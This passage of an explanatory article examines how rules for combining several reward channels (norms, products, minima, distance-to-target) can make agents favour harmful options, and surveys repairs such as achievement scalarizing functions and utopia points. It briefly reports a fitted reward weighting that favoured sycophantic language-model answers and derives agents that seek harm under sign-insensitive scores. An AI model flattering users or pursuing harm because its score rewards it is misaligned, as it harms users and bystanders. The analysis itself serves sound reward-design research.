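# Sign-insensitive aggregation of objectives: how combining rewards can make agents seek harm

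## Combining several objectives into one score

Agents with more than one objective usually rank their options by a single number. A delivery robot may be scored on speed and pedestrian safety, and a language model's answers on helpfulness and accuracy. The simplest way to combine such scores is to add them, and a worse result on either one then always lowers the total. If the scores can be negative, multiplying them or taking the length of the vector they form can give an option a high combined score because it is very bad. Other rules give the same combined score to a mild harm and a severe one. An agent that maximises the combined score will seek harm that raises it and do nothing to avoid harm that leaves it unchanged.

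"Sign-insensitive aggregation" describes this fault but is not an established technical term. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, decision making and social choice (the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision) discuss it as a failure of monotonicity. A rule is *monotone* if its score never rises when one input gets worse and the others stay the same.

### From several rewards to one

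In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, so as to collect more reward over time. Most research uses one reward. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, formalise the case with several, in which each action yields a vector of rewards, one for each objective. Their examples include a traffic controller that should cut delays and raise throughput, and a car that should save both time and fuel. Each number in the vector is a *reward channel*. A channel can also stand for a person, when the objectives are the interests of different people. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then a vector too:

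$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1} \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

This is the policy's expected total reward in each channel, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

It is often unclear from two policies' vectors which policy is better, since one may do well on delays and the other on throughput. An *aggregation function*, called a scalarization function in the reinforcement learning literature, combines the channels into one score, $S = f(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$, so that the policies can be ranked. The usual choice is a weighted sum with positive weights.

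Some outcomes can be compared without such a function. One outcome *Pareto-dominates* another when it is at least as good in every channel and better in at least one. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* when no available alternative dominates it, and the Pareto optimal outcomes form the Pareto front. The rule used to combine the channels still affects which of these outcomes a learner finds. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested two common rules in two simple game worlds and found that performance varied heavily with the environment and the shape of the front.

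Researchers disagree about whether an agent should have a single reward. David Silver and three colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising one reward is enough for general intelligence, partly because one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that a weighted sum can never favour certain good compromises, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priority. Keeping the rewards separate, as a vector, only postpones the aggregation. Roijers and colleagues observe that someone still collapses the vector into one utility before the agent carries out a policy, even if a user does so only mentally when picking from a menu of policies. The properties of the aggregation rule therefore matter on either view.

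The result can also depend on whether a designer applies the rule to each step's rewards or to their totals. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the score falls with distance from a *reference point*, a vector of target values, here (3, 3). An agent that earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0) reaches the target exactly and scores 0. Applying the same rule at each step and adding the results gives that agent −3.03. A weighted sum gives the same result either way, which is why standard single-reward algorithms can optimise it.

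### Five options under five rules

Suppose an agent has two channels, and in each the *zero point*, the value that counts as neither good nor bad, is 0. The agent can help both channels, help both a little, do nothing, help one and harm the other, or harm both. The Euclidean norm in the table is the length of the vector, $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, and like every norm it is never negative. The product is $x_1 x_2$. When the channels are people's utilities, economists call the product (or the geometric mean) Nash welfare. Bold marks the highest score in each column.

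| Option | Values | Euclidean norm | Product | Minimum | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help both | (4, 3) | 5 | 12 | **3** | 4 | **7** |
| Help a little | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Do nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help one, harm the other | (6, −5) | 7.81 | −30 | −5 | **6** | 1 |
| Harm both | (−6, −8) | **10** | **48** | −8 | −6 | −14 |

"Harm both" comes first under both the norm, with 10, and the product, with 48, because squaring removes the minus signs and multiplying two negative numbers cancels them. Every other option on the list Pareto-dominates it, so an agent that maximised either score would choose the worst option over four that are better for both channels. The rankings differ for the remaining options. Under the norm, (6, −5) comes second, ahead of helping both, and doing nothing comes last because any nonzero vector has a positive norm.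 Under the product, (6, −5) comes last.

The maximum ranks (6, −5) first because the option's score of 6 does not reflect the harm in the second channel. The option is Pareto optimal, so a dominance check would not rule it out.

The minimum and the sum both favour helping both channels. But the sum gives (6, −5) a score of 1 and doing nothing a score of 0. If those are the only two options, an agent that maximises the sum will choose (6, −5), which lowers the second channel by 5 to raise the first by 6. That trade is acceptable if the channels represent fuel and time, but much less acceptable if the second represents a bystander's health.

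### Monotonicity, and three ways to lose harm

The partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ measures how fast the score changes when channel $i$ changes a little and the other channels stay fixed. For a smooth rule, monotonicity is the condition

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every channel } i \text{ and all values of } x_1, \ldots, x_n.$$

If the derivative of the score with respect to a channel is negative, the rule has a *sign reversal*, so the score rises when the channel gets worse. If the derivative is zero over a range of values, the rule has a *flat region*, where the channel can get worse without lowering the score. *Compensation* occurs even when every derivative is positive, because harm in one channel lowers the score but gains in other channels outweigh it.

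The derivative of the norm with respect to $x_i$ is $x_i / \lVert x \rVert$, which has the same sign as $x_i$ and does not exist at (0, 0). At (−6, −8), the derivative for the first channel is −0.6, and lowering that channel to −7 raises the norm from 10 to 10.63. The derivative of the product with respect to one channel is the value of the other, so one more unit of harm to the first channel at (−6, −8) raises the product from 48 to 56. At (6, −5), the agent can raise the product from −30 to −25 by helping the first channel less, which lowers that channel from 6 to 5.

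The maximum has derivative 1 in the highest channel and 0 elsewhere. At (6, −5), the second channel could fall to −500 and the score would still be 6. The minimum also has a flat region, which is easier to overlook. Its score for the same option is −5, so the first channel could fall from 6 to −5 without changing the score. Only the sum has derivative 1 in both channels everywhere, and it prefers (6, −5) to (0, 0) only because the gain of 6 outweighs the loss of 5.

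Minima and maxima have corners at which no derivative exists, so the general literature on aggregation compares whole vectors. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, calls a function $A$ nondecreasing if

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; A(x) \le A(x'),$$

or in words, "increasing a partial value cannot decrease the result". It is strictly increasing if, in addition, any improvement in any channel raises the score. Sign reversal breaks the weaker condition. A flat region breaks only the strict one. Compensation breaks neither, and a designer who tests a rule for monotonicity will not find it. Marichal in fact treats it as the ordinary behaviour of averages, in which a good score on one criterion makes up for a bad score on another.

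Fields differ in how they treat this condition. *On lattices with a smallest set of aggregation functions* (2018) makes it part of the definition, so a rule with sign reversal would not count as an aggregation function. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, it is an assumption about the user. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) and the survey by Roijers and colleagues both describe a class of rules in which improving some objective without worsening any other always raises the score. Such a rule can never rank a Pareto-dominated option first. Roijers and colleagues call this "quite a minimal constraint" and find it hard to think of a rule that violates it "without employing a highly unnatural notion of reward". The table suggests that violations arise more easily, because norms and products are common formulas and negative rewards are common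 as penalties. Both formulas are monotone when all values are positive, so a designer who tested them only on positive numbers would not notice the problem.

Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, uses a looser definition that requires the score to move in one direction as a channel rises but allows that direction to be down. Even the product meets this definition when the other channel is held fixed. The difference mattered in Williams's own experiment, which used separate scoring models for a dozen principles, such as factuality and toxicity, and fitted the weights of a weighted sum to data on human preferences. Only the sycophancy channel received a negative weight, because people had preferred the more sycophantic answers. A negative weight reverses the sign at every value of the channel, so the score rises as the answer does worse on that principle.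 Williams points out that a developer can reset the weight to zero or above, which slightly reduces accuracy on the same data.

### The sign of a value and the direction of a change

Monotonicity concerns only the direction of a change. A fall from 6 to 5 is a change for the worse even though both values are good, and a rise from −8 to −6 is an improvement that still leaves the channel in a bad state. Calling an option good or bad in itself also requires a zero point, which many scales do not have. Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2014), in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, note that standard decision theory fixes utilities only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant, which moves the zero. A ranking built on such utilities can identify the best available choice, but that choice may still be detrimental. Marichal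 similarly distinguishes an interval scale such as degrees Celsius, where zero is a convention, from a ratio scale such as length, where zero is real.

The zero point of a scale is a convention, but some rules depend on it. Adding 10 to every value in the table gives (14, 13), (11, 11), (10, 10), (16, 5) and (4, 2). This doesn't change which option is better for whom, and the sum, minimum and maximum rank the five options as before. But the shift alone gives "harm both" the lowest norm (4.47) and the lowest product (8), so these two rules no longer prefer it.

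The minimum and maximum are guaranteed to preserve their rankings only when both channels shift by the same amount, because they compare one channel with another. For example, adding 10 to the second channel alone makes the minimum rank "help one, harm the other" first, with a score of 5. Adding a constant to either channel never changes the sum's ranking.

### From the score to the training of a language model

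Developers apply these rules to language models in the later stages of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides that method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and use them to train a *reward model*, which scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In Williams's variant, another AI supplies the judgements. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) gives the usual assumption behind reward models, that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $r$ is an answer's score and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so the scores have no natural zero.

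Developers in this setting commonly use several reward channels and mostly add them. Nearly all earlier work on language models with several objectives used a weighted sum, according to Xiong and Singh. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports training a reasoning model on the plain sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. A later stage added a reward for keeping to one language, equal to the share of words in the target language. DeepSeek also built separate reward models for helpfulness and safety but did not add their rewards. Each general query belonged to one dataset or the other and received only the matching reward.

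Williams compared weighted sums with the minimum, the median, the geometric mean and several other rules. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the trained models head to head, the differences between rules were indistinguishable from noise. This is some evidence that the choice of rule matters little for average quality in small models. But GPT-4-Turbo judged which answer was better overall, so it could have missed a rule that neglected one channel.

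Training also includes a brake. The *KL penalty* lowers the objective in proportion to how far the policy has drifted from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this stage. Xiong and Singh write the objective as expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

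Suppose the reference policy is 500 times as likely to help both channels as to harm both, and the reward is the Euclidean norm, which gives helping a score of 5 and harming a score of 10. At $\beta = 1$, the odds in favour of helping shrink to about 3.4 to 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, harming both becomes about 44 times as likely as helping both. A strong penalty delays the damage from a reversed score but doesn't correct the score.

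What moves the policy during training is the *advantage*, the amount by which an output scored better or worse than a baseline. An older algorithm, PPO, estimates the baseline with an additional trained model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which samples a group of outputs for the same question and uses their average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

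Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $G$ is the group size, and std is the standard deviation. *COPO* (2025) explains that training makes outputs with rewards above the group average more likely and outputs with rewards below it less likely.

In a group of five outputs, one for each option in the table, using the sum as the reward gives "help both" an advantage of 0.99 and "harm both" an advantage of −1.68. Using the norm gives "harm both" 1.23, "help both" 0.04 and "do nothing" −1.15. Training on the norm would therefore make the model more likely to harm both and less likely to do nothing, and would barely change how likely it is to help both.

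Subtracting the mean makes the zero of the combined score irrelevant, because a constant added to every reward in the group cancels. The zero of each channel still matters, because the aggregation function is applied before the mean is subtracted. A positive advantage also doesn't mean that an output is good. In a group of two with total rewards of −10 and −14, the output at −10 gets an advantage of 0.71 and becomes more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that when most outputs in a group have the same score, their advantages go towards zero, however many of them were wrong.

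Dividing by the standard deviation discards information about size. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that two outputs with total rewards of 0 and 1 get advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071, and that totals of 0 and 2 get the same advantages. Some developers, including DeepSeek in its V3.2 model, leave out the division, which restores the difference. Liu and colleagues instead propose normalising each channel separately within the group, adding the results, and normalising again over the whole batch. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) states both methods with positive weights on the channels. In tests on tool use, mathematics and code, separate normalisation gave better results than plain GRPO, though the rewards measured things like correctness, format and length, and none measured harm to anyone.

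Normalising each channel separately limits how much a severe harm can lower an output's score. Suppose a group has two outputs, one that scores (6, −5), with the harm in the second channel, and one that does nothing and scores (0, 0). After normalisation, the first output has 0.7071 in one channel and −0.7071 in the other, which add up to zero. The values for doing nothing also add up to zero, so the two outputs tie, and they would still tie if the −5 were −500. Larger groups raise the limit but don't remove it. In a group of 16, the number of outputs that DeepSeek sampled per question for its reasoning model, no output can fall more than 3.75 standard deviations below a channel's mean, however severe the harm.

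## Norms, squares and distances from a target

The Euclidean norm, which puts "harm both" first among the five options, belongs to a family, the $L_p$ norms, and the whole family has the same fault:

$$\lVert x \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1.$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the sum of the absolute values, and $p = 2$ gives the Euclidean norm. As $p$ goes to infinity, the result approaches the largest absolute value in the vector, called the Chebyshev norm (Tchebycheff in an older spelling). At (−6, −8) the three norms are 14, 10 and 8. For any $p$, (−6, −8) and (6, 8) get the same score, because the formula takes absolute values first.

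Choosing a different $p$ doesn't help, because every $L_p$ norm ranks the five options in the same order as the Euclidean norm. Positive weights on the channels don't restore the sign either, since they only multiply the absolute values.

For finite $p$ and a nonzero channel, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \lVert x \rVert_p}{\partial x_i} = \operatorname{sign}(x_i)\left(\frac{|x_i|}{\lVert x \rVert_p}\right)^{p-1}.$$

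The second factor is always positive, so the derivative has the sign of the channel, as it does for the Euclidean norm. When $p$ is above 1, the incentive to push a negative channel further down grows with the harm. Under the Euclidean norm, with the second channel at −8, the derivative in the first channel is −0.12 when that channel is at −1 and −0.93 when it is at −20. The sum of squares ranks options as the Euclidean norm does, but its derivative is $2x_i$, so each further unit of harm adds more to the score than the one before.

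An agent that improves its score in small steps raises both channels if it starts at (1, 1) and lowers both if it starts at (−1, −1). Two copies of the same agent could therefore become helpful or harmful depending on whether their first attempts gave positive or negative values in the channels.

### Extremes over balance

Norms are also convex, which means that for any two outcomes $x$ and $y$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

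$$\lVert \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\, y \rVert \le \lambda \lVert x \rVert + (1-\lambda) \lVert y \rVert.$$

Under a norm, a compromise between two outcomes can never score higher than both of them. For example, (6, 0) and (0, 6) both have a Euclidean norm of 6, while the point halfway between them, (3, 3), has a norm of only 4.24. The norm is monotone when all values are zero or above, as they are here, but an agent that maximised it would still neglect one channel to build up the other.

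The nearest published case to an agent of this kind comes from game theory. In *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) study games in which every outcome gives a player a vector of payoffs, which the player turns into a single utility. In one of their games, the first player's utility is the sum of the squared payoffs and the second player's is the product. Payoffs of (3, 1) are worth 10 to the first player and payoffs of (2, 2) only 8, so the first player prefers imbalance. The same payoffs are worth 3 and 4 to the second player, who prefers balance. None of the payoffs is negative, so the game illustrates the preference for extremes but not for harm.

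No known experiment has trained an agent to maximise a raw norm over channels that could go negative, so the claim that such an agent would seek harm rests on the derivative. The derivation is simple and leaves little doubt about what the score rewards, but it can't show how quickly a real learner would find the harmful options or whether its designers would notice first.

Convexity can also make an agent gamble when outcomes are uncertain. A designer can apply the utility function to each outcome and then average the results, or average the payoffs first and then apply the function. Rădulescu and colleagues consider the first criterion correct when a single play matters and the second when the user cares about the average over many plays. Suppose an agent can take (5, 5) for certain or toss a coin that yields either (10, 10) or (−10, −10). Scoring each outcome by its Euclidean norm gives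 the coin toss 14.14 and the certain option 7.07, so the agent gambles. Averaging the payoffs first gives the coin toss (0, 0), which scores 0, so the agent takes (5, 5). The second criterion avoids the gamble in this case, but it would still rank a certain (−10, −10) above (5, 5).

### Minimising the distance to a target

In practice, designers mostly use norms the other way round. They choose a target and minimise the distance to it. The best-known version is goal programming, which the operations researchers Charnes and Cooper proposed and which Ogryczak (1994), in *A Goal Programming model of the reference point method*, calls the most commonly used technique for decisions with several criteria. The user sets an *aspiration level* for each objective, and the program looks for the outcome with the smallest weighted deviation from those levels. Šipošová, in *Weighted Scalarization Related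 to L_p-Metric and Pareto Optimality*, gives the general form:

$$d(x) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(w_i\,|g_i - x_i|\big)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $g_i$ is the target for channel $i$ and $w_i$ is the channel's weight. The agent minimises $d$, so its score is $-d$. This score correctly rises as a channel improves towards its target, but it falls as the channel improves beyond the target. Maximising a norm causes the same sign reversal below zero.

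Andrzej Wierzbicki, who developed an alternative to goal programming at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, made this his main objection. *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support* (Wierzbicki, 1998) bases the objection on the requirement that a score should be monotone if its best option is to be Pareto optimal. A norm is "not monotone when its argument crosses zero", and in goal programming that argument is the gap between the outcome and the target. If the target is attainable, the gap can reach zero and the optimizer stops there, since no distance is smaller than zero.

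An agent with a target of (3, 3) chooses between two options, (3, 3) and (5, 4), where higher is better in both channels. The first option is at distance 0 from the target and the second is at distance $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.24$, so the agent chooses (3, 3), although (5, 4) is higher in both.

The agent may also fall short of the target when it could have exceeded it. Suppose that (3, 3) is unavailable and the alternative to (5, 4) is (2, 2), at a distance of 1.41. The agent now picks (2, 2), which falls short of the target in both channels, over (5, 4), which exceeds it in both. If the better option exceeds the target by enough, the agent will even choose harm. For example, (8, 8) is 7.07 from (3, 3) and (−1, −1) is 5.66 from it, so an agent with only those two options would pick (−1, −1) and harm both channels.

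Ogryczak demonstrated the fault with a problem in which two costs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, should both be as low as possible, subject to $3x_1 + 4x_2 \ge 30$, $x_1 \ge 2$ and $x_2 \ge 3$. With a target of (5, 5), goal programming returned (5, 5), although both costs could have been reduced to 4.29. With a target of (1, 8), the version that adds up the deviations returned (2, 8), although (2, 6) was available. Ogryczak had weighted each unit above target by 1 and each unit below it by 0.9, so reducing the second cost from 8 to 6 would have added 1.8 to the total deviation.

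Ogryczak tried eight targets. The version that adds deviations and the version that uses only the largest deviation each returned a dominated outcome for three of them. The additive version would have failed for the same three targets with any positive weights. When he allowed only whole numbers, the additive version failed for four targets and the other version for six, though in some of these cases an equally close Pareto optimal outcome existed and the software happened to return the dominated one. Choosing better targets is not a reliable remedy because, as Ogryczak says, nobody can tell in advance which targets are good in a complicated real problem.

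A more serious defence of goal programming draws on the work of the economist Herbert Simon. He argued that people in organisations set aspiration levels and stop looking once they find a decision that meets them, rather than maximising anything. He called this *satisficing*. Goal programming reproduces this behaviour quite accurately. Wierzbicki accepts Simon's description of people but rejects it as a design for software.

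Wierzbicki's own model, in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (1980), has a boss who sets aspiration levels and a staff who prepare plans. If the levels are out of reach, the staff come as close as they can. If they are just attainable, the staff meet them exactly. If they are attainable with something to spare, the staff use the surplus to improve the plan further. Goal programming differs only in the last case, where it stops at the target. Which approach is correct depends on whether more is always better in every channel, as Wierzbicki's model assumes by taking the boss's preferences to be monotone. When a channel has a right amount, as room temperature does, stopping at the target is correct.

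### Putting the target out of reach

One repair is to keep the distance but move the target so that it is better than anything attainable in every channel. No outcome can then overshoot it, and the reversed region is never used. Milan Zeleny's *displaced ideal* method, from 1976, works this way. Wierzbicki reports that minimising the distance to a sufficiently distant target gives only Pareto optimal outcomes, whatever the norm or the shape of the attainable set. He objects that people like goal programming because they can state what would satisfy them, which they cannot do if the method accepts only unrealistic goals.

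In *Attainability of properly efficient points via weighted norm scalarization*, Neussel and Stein (2026) distinguish two such targets. The *ideal point* is the best value of each objective taken separately, and a *utopia point* is any point strictly better than the ideal in every component. Every gap between a utopia point and an attainable outcome has the same sign, so they can leave out the absolute value. In the example, the ideal point is (5, 4) and (6, 5) is a utopia point. The option (5, 4) is now 1.41 from the utopia point and (3, 3) is 3.61 from it, so the agent picks (5, 4), the better option.

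With the target out of reach, convexity becomes an advantage. Maximising a convex function favours extremes, but minimising one favours balance. Suppose the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). A weighted sum can never choose (4, 4), because if the weights add up to 1, one of the extremes always scores at least 5 and the compromise always scores 4. Distances from the utopia point (11, 11) depend on $p$:

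| Option | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ | Chebyshev ($p = \infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) or (0, 10) | **12** | 11.05 | 11 |
| (4, 4) | 14 | **9.90** | **7** |

Bold marks the smallest distance in each column. At $p = 1$ the distance behaves like the sum and picks an extreme. Šipošová notes that the two are equivalent whenever each target is that objective's maximum. Larger values of $p$ can reach compromises that a weighted sum misses. Neussel and Stein give a formula for how large $p$ must be once the user sets a limit on acceptable trade-offs between objectives.

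The Chebyshev distance reaches the most compromises, but it counts only the channel furthest from its target, so some different options tie. From a target of (6, 6), the options (3, 3) and (3, 5) are both at a distance of 3, and the agent may pick either. Adding a small term breaks such ties, and the second repair also uses this term.

### Achievement scalarizing functions

The other repair keeps the realistic target and replaces the distance. An *achievement scalarizing function* scores an outcome by how far it lies above or below the target, and it keeps the sign. The simplest form that Wierzbicki gives is

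$$\sigma(x, g) = \min_{i}\,(x_i - g_i) + \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - g_i),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The agent maximises $\sigma$. The first term is the result in the channel that does worst against its target, and the second is a small share of the total surplus. No absolute value appears. Where one channel is clearly the worst, the derivative is $1 + \varepsilon$ in that channel and $\varepsilon$ in the others, so the score rises whenever any channel improves, above the target as well as below it.

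The next table ranks the example's options from worst to best, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Because the options now include (8, 8), the utopia point has to move to (9, 9).

| Option | Distance to (3, 3) | Distance to (9, 9) | Achievement, target (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 5.66 | 14.14 | −4.08 |
| (2, 2) | 1.41 | 9.90 | −1.02 |
| (3, 3) | **0** | 8.49 | 0 |
| (5, 4) | 2.24 | 6.40 | 1.03 |
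| (8, 8) | 7.07 | **1.41** | **5.10** |

Only the distance to the attainable target puts the options in the wrong order. The achievement function and the distance to the utopia point both rank them correctly, but the achievement function does so with a target that a person might set. Its score is also easier to interpret, because 0 means the outcome meets the target exactly. If even the best available score is negative, the target is unattainable.

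The method also works on the five options from the first table. With doing nothing (0, 0) as the target, helping both scores 3.07, helping a little 1.02, doing nothing 0, helping one and harming the other −4.99, and harming both −8.14. Unlike the sum, the method ranks doing nothing above helping one and harming the other (6, −5).

It still allows some compensation. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and two channels, an outcome one unit below target in the first channel scores 0 if the second exceeds its target by 101 units. That exchange rate is $1 + 1/\varepsilon$, the limit on trade-offs that Wierzbicki derives for the general case. A designer can make $\varepsilon$ smaller to allow less compensation. At $\varepsilon = 0$ compensation disappears but the flat region returns, which is why Wierzbicki warns against using the minimum alone.

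Achievement functions can also weight shortfalls more heavily than surpluses. Wierzbicki lets the user set two levels for each objective, an aspiration level that would be good to reach and a reservation level that the outcome should reach if at all possible. The score for each objective is then a line that bends at these two levels. Its slope is always positive, and the designer can make it steepest below the reservation level.

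Ogryczak describes Wierzbicki's method as goal programming with a single change of sign. Goal programming gives a positive weight to deviations on both sides of the target, so it penalizes beating the target. Wierzbicki's method makes the weight on the good side negative, which rewards beating the target. In Ogryczak's test problem, the modified program returned a Pareto optimal outcome for each of the eight targets, with and without the restriction to whole numbers.

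An earlier formula shows more directly what it takes to maximise a norm safely. Wierzbicki, in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, started from the size of the difference between outcome and target, and subtracted a penalty for shortfalls. With higher values as better, one version of the score is

$$s(x) = \lVert x - g \rVert^2 - \rho\,\lVert (g - x)_+ \rVert^2,$$

where $(g - x)_+$ keeps the shortfalls and replaces everything else with 0. Wierzbicki proved that the rule is monotone when $\rho$ is greater than 1. With a target of (0, 0), "harm both" has a squared norm of 100, all of it shortfall. At $\rho = 0$ there is no penalty and the option scores 100. At $\rho = 1$ it scores 0, the same as doing nothing. At $\rho = 2$ it scores −100, while helping both scores 25 throughout. The penalty must more than cancel the harm's contribution to the norm, and a designer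 who sets it too low will still have an agent that gains from harm. Even at $\rho = 2$, (6, −5) scores 11 and beats doing nothing, so this rule allows much more compensation than the later one.

Achievement functions date from around 1980, but de Castro found that the literature had quoted their basic properties without formal proofs, and supplied the proofs in *On Bivariate Achievement Scalarizing Functions*. De Castro stresses that an achievement function is not a norm, which is why the target can lie anywhere, attainable or not.

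### Chebyshev distance in reinforcement learning

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning mostly took the first repair. In 2013, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing actions by their Chebyshev distance from a utopia point. The agent keeps a separate estimate $\hat{Q}_i(s,a)$ of the future reward in each channel $i$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then scores each action by

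$$\max_{i}\; w_i\,\big|\hat{Q}_i(s,a) - z_i\big|$$

and picks the action with the lowest score, except for one step in ten or so, when it explores at random. The utopia point $z$ isn't known in advance, so the agent sets each $z_i$ to the best value it has recorded so far in that channel, plus a constant $\tau$.

One of their two tests was Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine looks for one of ten treasures. Larger treasures lie further away, and each step gives a time reward of −1, so the time channel is always negative. Maximising a raw norm would therefore encourage the agent to waste time. Fetching the largest treasure, worth 124, in 19 steps gives (−19, 124), with a norm of 125. Wandering about for another 300 steps first would give (−319, 124) and raise the norm to 342. Minimising the distance to a utopia point avoids this problem, because extra steps take the agent further from the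 best possible time.

The ten Pareto optimal policies in this world form a concave front, so a weighted sum can find only those at the ends. Across a range of weights, it found two of the ten, while the Chebyshev rule found eight. In the second test, an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. There the Chebyshev rule found 38 policies that were not dominated by any other policy it found, and the weighted sum found 25 such policies.

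Shah and Jeewa repeated the comparison in November 2025 and got a much weaker result. In Deep Sea Treasure, the Chebyshev rule found only three of the ten solutions and the weighted sum again found two. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated options instead of combining the channels with weights, found nine. In a second world with three kinds of object to collect, the weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev rule, finding 12 solutions against 9 and scoring 71.38 against 49 on *hypervolume*, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes the solutions dominate. Both rules also found good solutions during training and then lost them.

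Shah and Jeewa suspect that each rule is biased towards certain regions of the solution space. Another likely cause is that the agent applies the Chebyshev distance only to future reward, ignoring what it has already collected. This omission can change the agent's choice of action under a nonlinear rule, but not under a weighted sum. The experiments test coverage of the Pareto front and provide little evidence about harm, because the utopia point was meant to keep the agent out of the reversed region.

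### A utopia point set too low

A utopia point that some outcome can exceed is an attainable target, so Wierzbicki's objection applies to it. Suppose an agent has so far seen nothing better than (1, 1) and uses $\tau = 1$, so that its utopia point is (2, 2). With equal weights of 1, the Chebyshev distance is 1 for (1, 1), 1 for (3, 3) and 3 for (5, 4). The agent is indifferent between the first two and avoids (5, 4), the best of the three.

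Van Moffaert's running update reduces this problem. Once the agent has recorded (5, 4), the utopia point moves to (6, 5), and the distances become 5 for (1, 1), 3 for (3, 3) and 1 for (5, 4). But until the agent comes across (5, 4), a low utopia point may steer it away. If a designer fixes the utopia point by hand and sets it too low, nothing corrects it. Shah and Jeewa tried values of $\tau$ from 1 to 6 and found little difference in the solutions, which suggests that the utopia point was high enough in their worlds.

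A moving target has drawbacks of its own, because the score of an unchanged outcome drops whenever the agent finds a new best value. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for allocating resources among competing demands, rescales each objective so that the best value so far counts as 1. It acknowledges that this may make training somewhat unstable when the agent finds a new best value, but reports that the agent eventually learns the optimal behaviour.

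Recent methods avoid the reversal in a simpler way, by leaving out the absolute value. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, train robots with a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule:

$$S(x) = -\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - x_i)}{\mu}\right)$$

The derivative in channel $i$ is $w_i$ multiplied by that channel's share of the sum, and both are positive wherever $z$ lies. The parameter $\mu$ controls the smoothing. When it is small, nearly all of the training signal comes from the channel furthest from its target, and when it is large, the rule behaves like a weighted sum. Murillo-González and colleagues adjust $\mu$ during training according to how strongly the objectives pull the policy in conflicting directions. They also rescale every channel to between 0 and 1 and fix the utopia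 point above 1, so no channel can reach it.

*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses the same formula and requires each component of the utopia point to be at least as high as any attainable value. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the smooth rule to policies that already satisfy a set of safety constraints. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the Chebyshev rule for losses that are never negative, so zero is the best possible value and the origin can serve as the target. If a loss could fall below zero, taking its absolute value would push the agent to raise the loss back toward zero.

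Without the absolute value, the smooth formula approaches the lowest value of $w_i(x_i - z_i)$ across the channels as $\mu$ approaches zero. This is the main term of a weighted achievement function, so the two repairs nearly coincide. A utopia point set too low then no longer penalizes improvement, but it reverses the effect of the weights once the channels rise above it. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If both channels are one unit below the utopia point, their terms are −0.8 and −0.2, and the agent works on the first channel, as the designer intended. If both are one unit above it, the terms are 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent works on the second channel, which has the lower weight.

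## When deviation in either direction should count

When more of something is always better, an objective shouldn't penalize exceeding the target, but some quantities have a right amount. A person's body temperature can be too high or too low, and a household can run out of food or buy so much that it rots. For such quantities, a designer has good reason to ignore the sign of a deviation, provided the agent tries to make the deviation small.

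### Drive and set points

Organisms keep internal conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow bounds, a process called *homeostasis*. The value that the organism defends is a *set point*. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a theory of reward on this idea. They describe an animal's internal state as a vector $h$, with one component for each regulated quantity, and define its *drive* as a distance from the vector of set points $h^*$:

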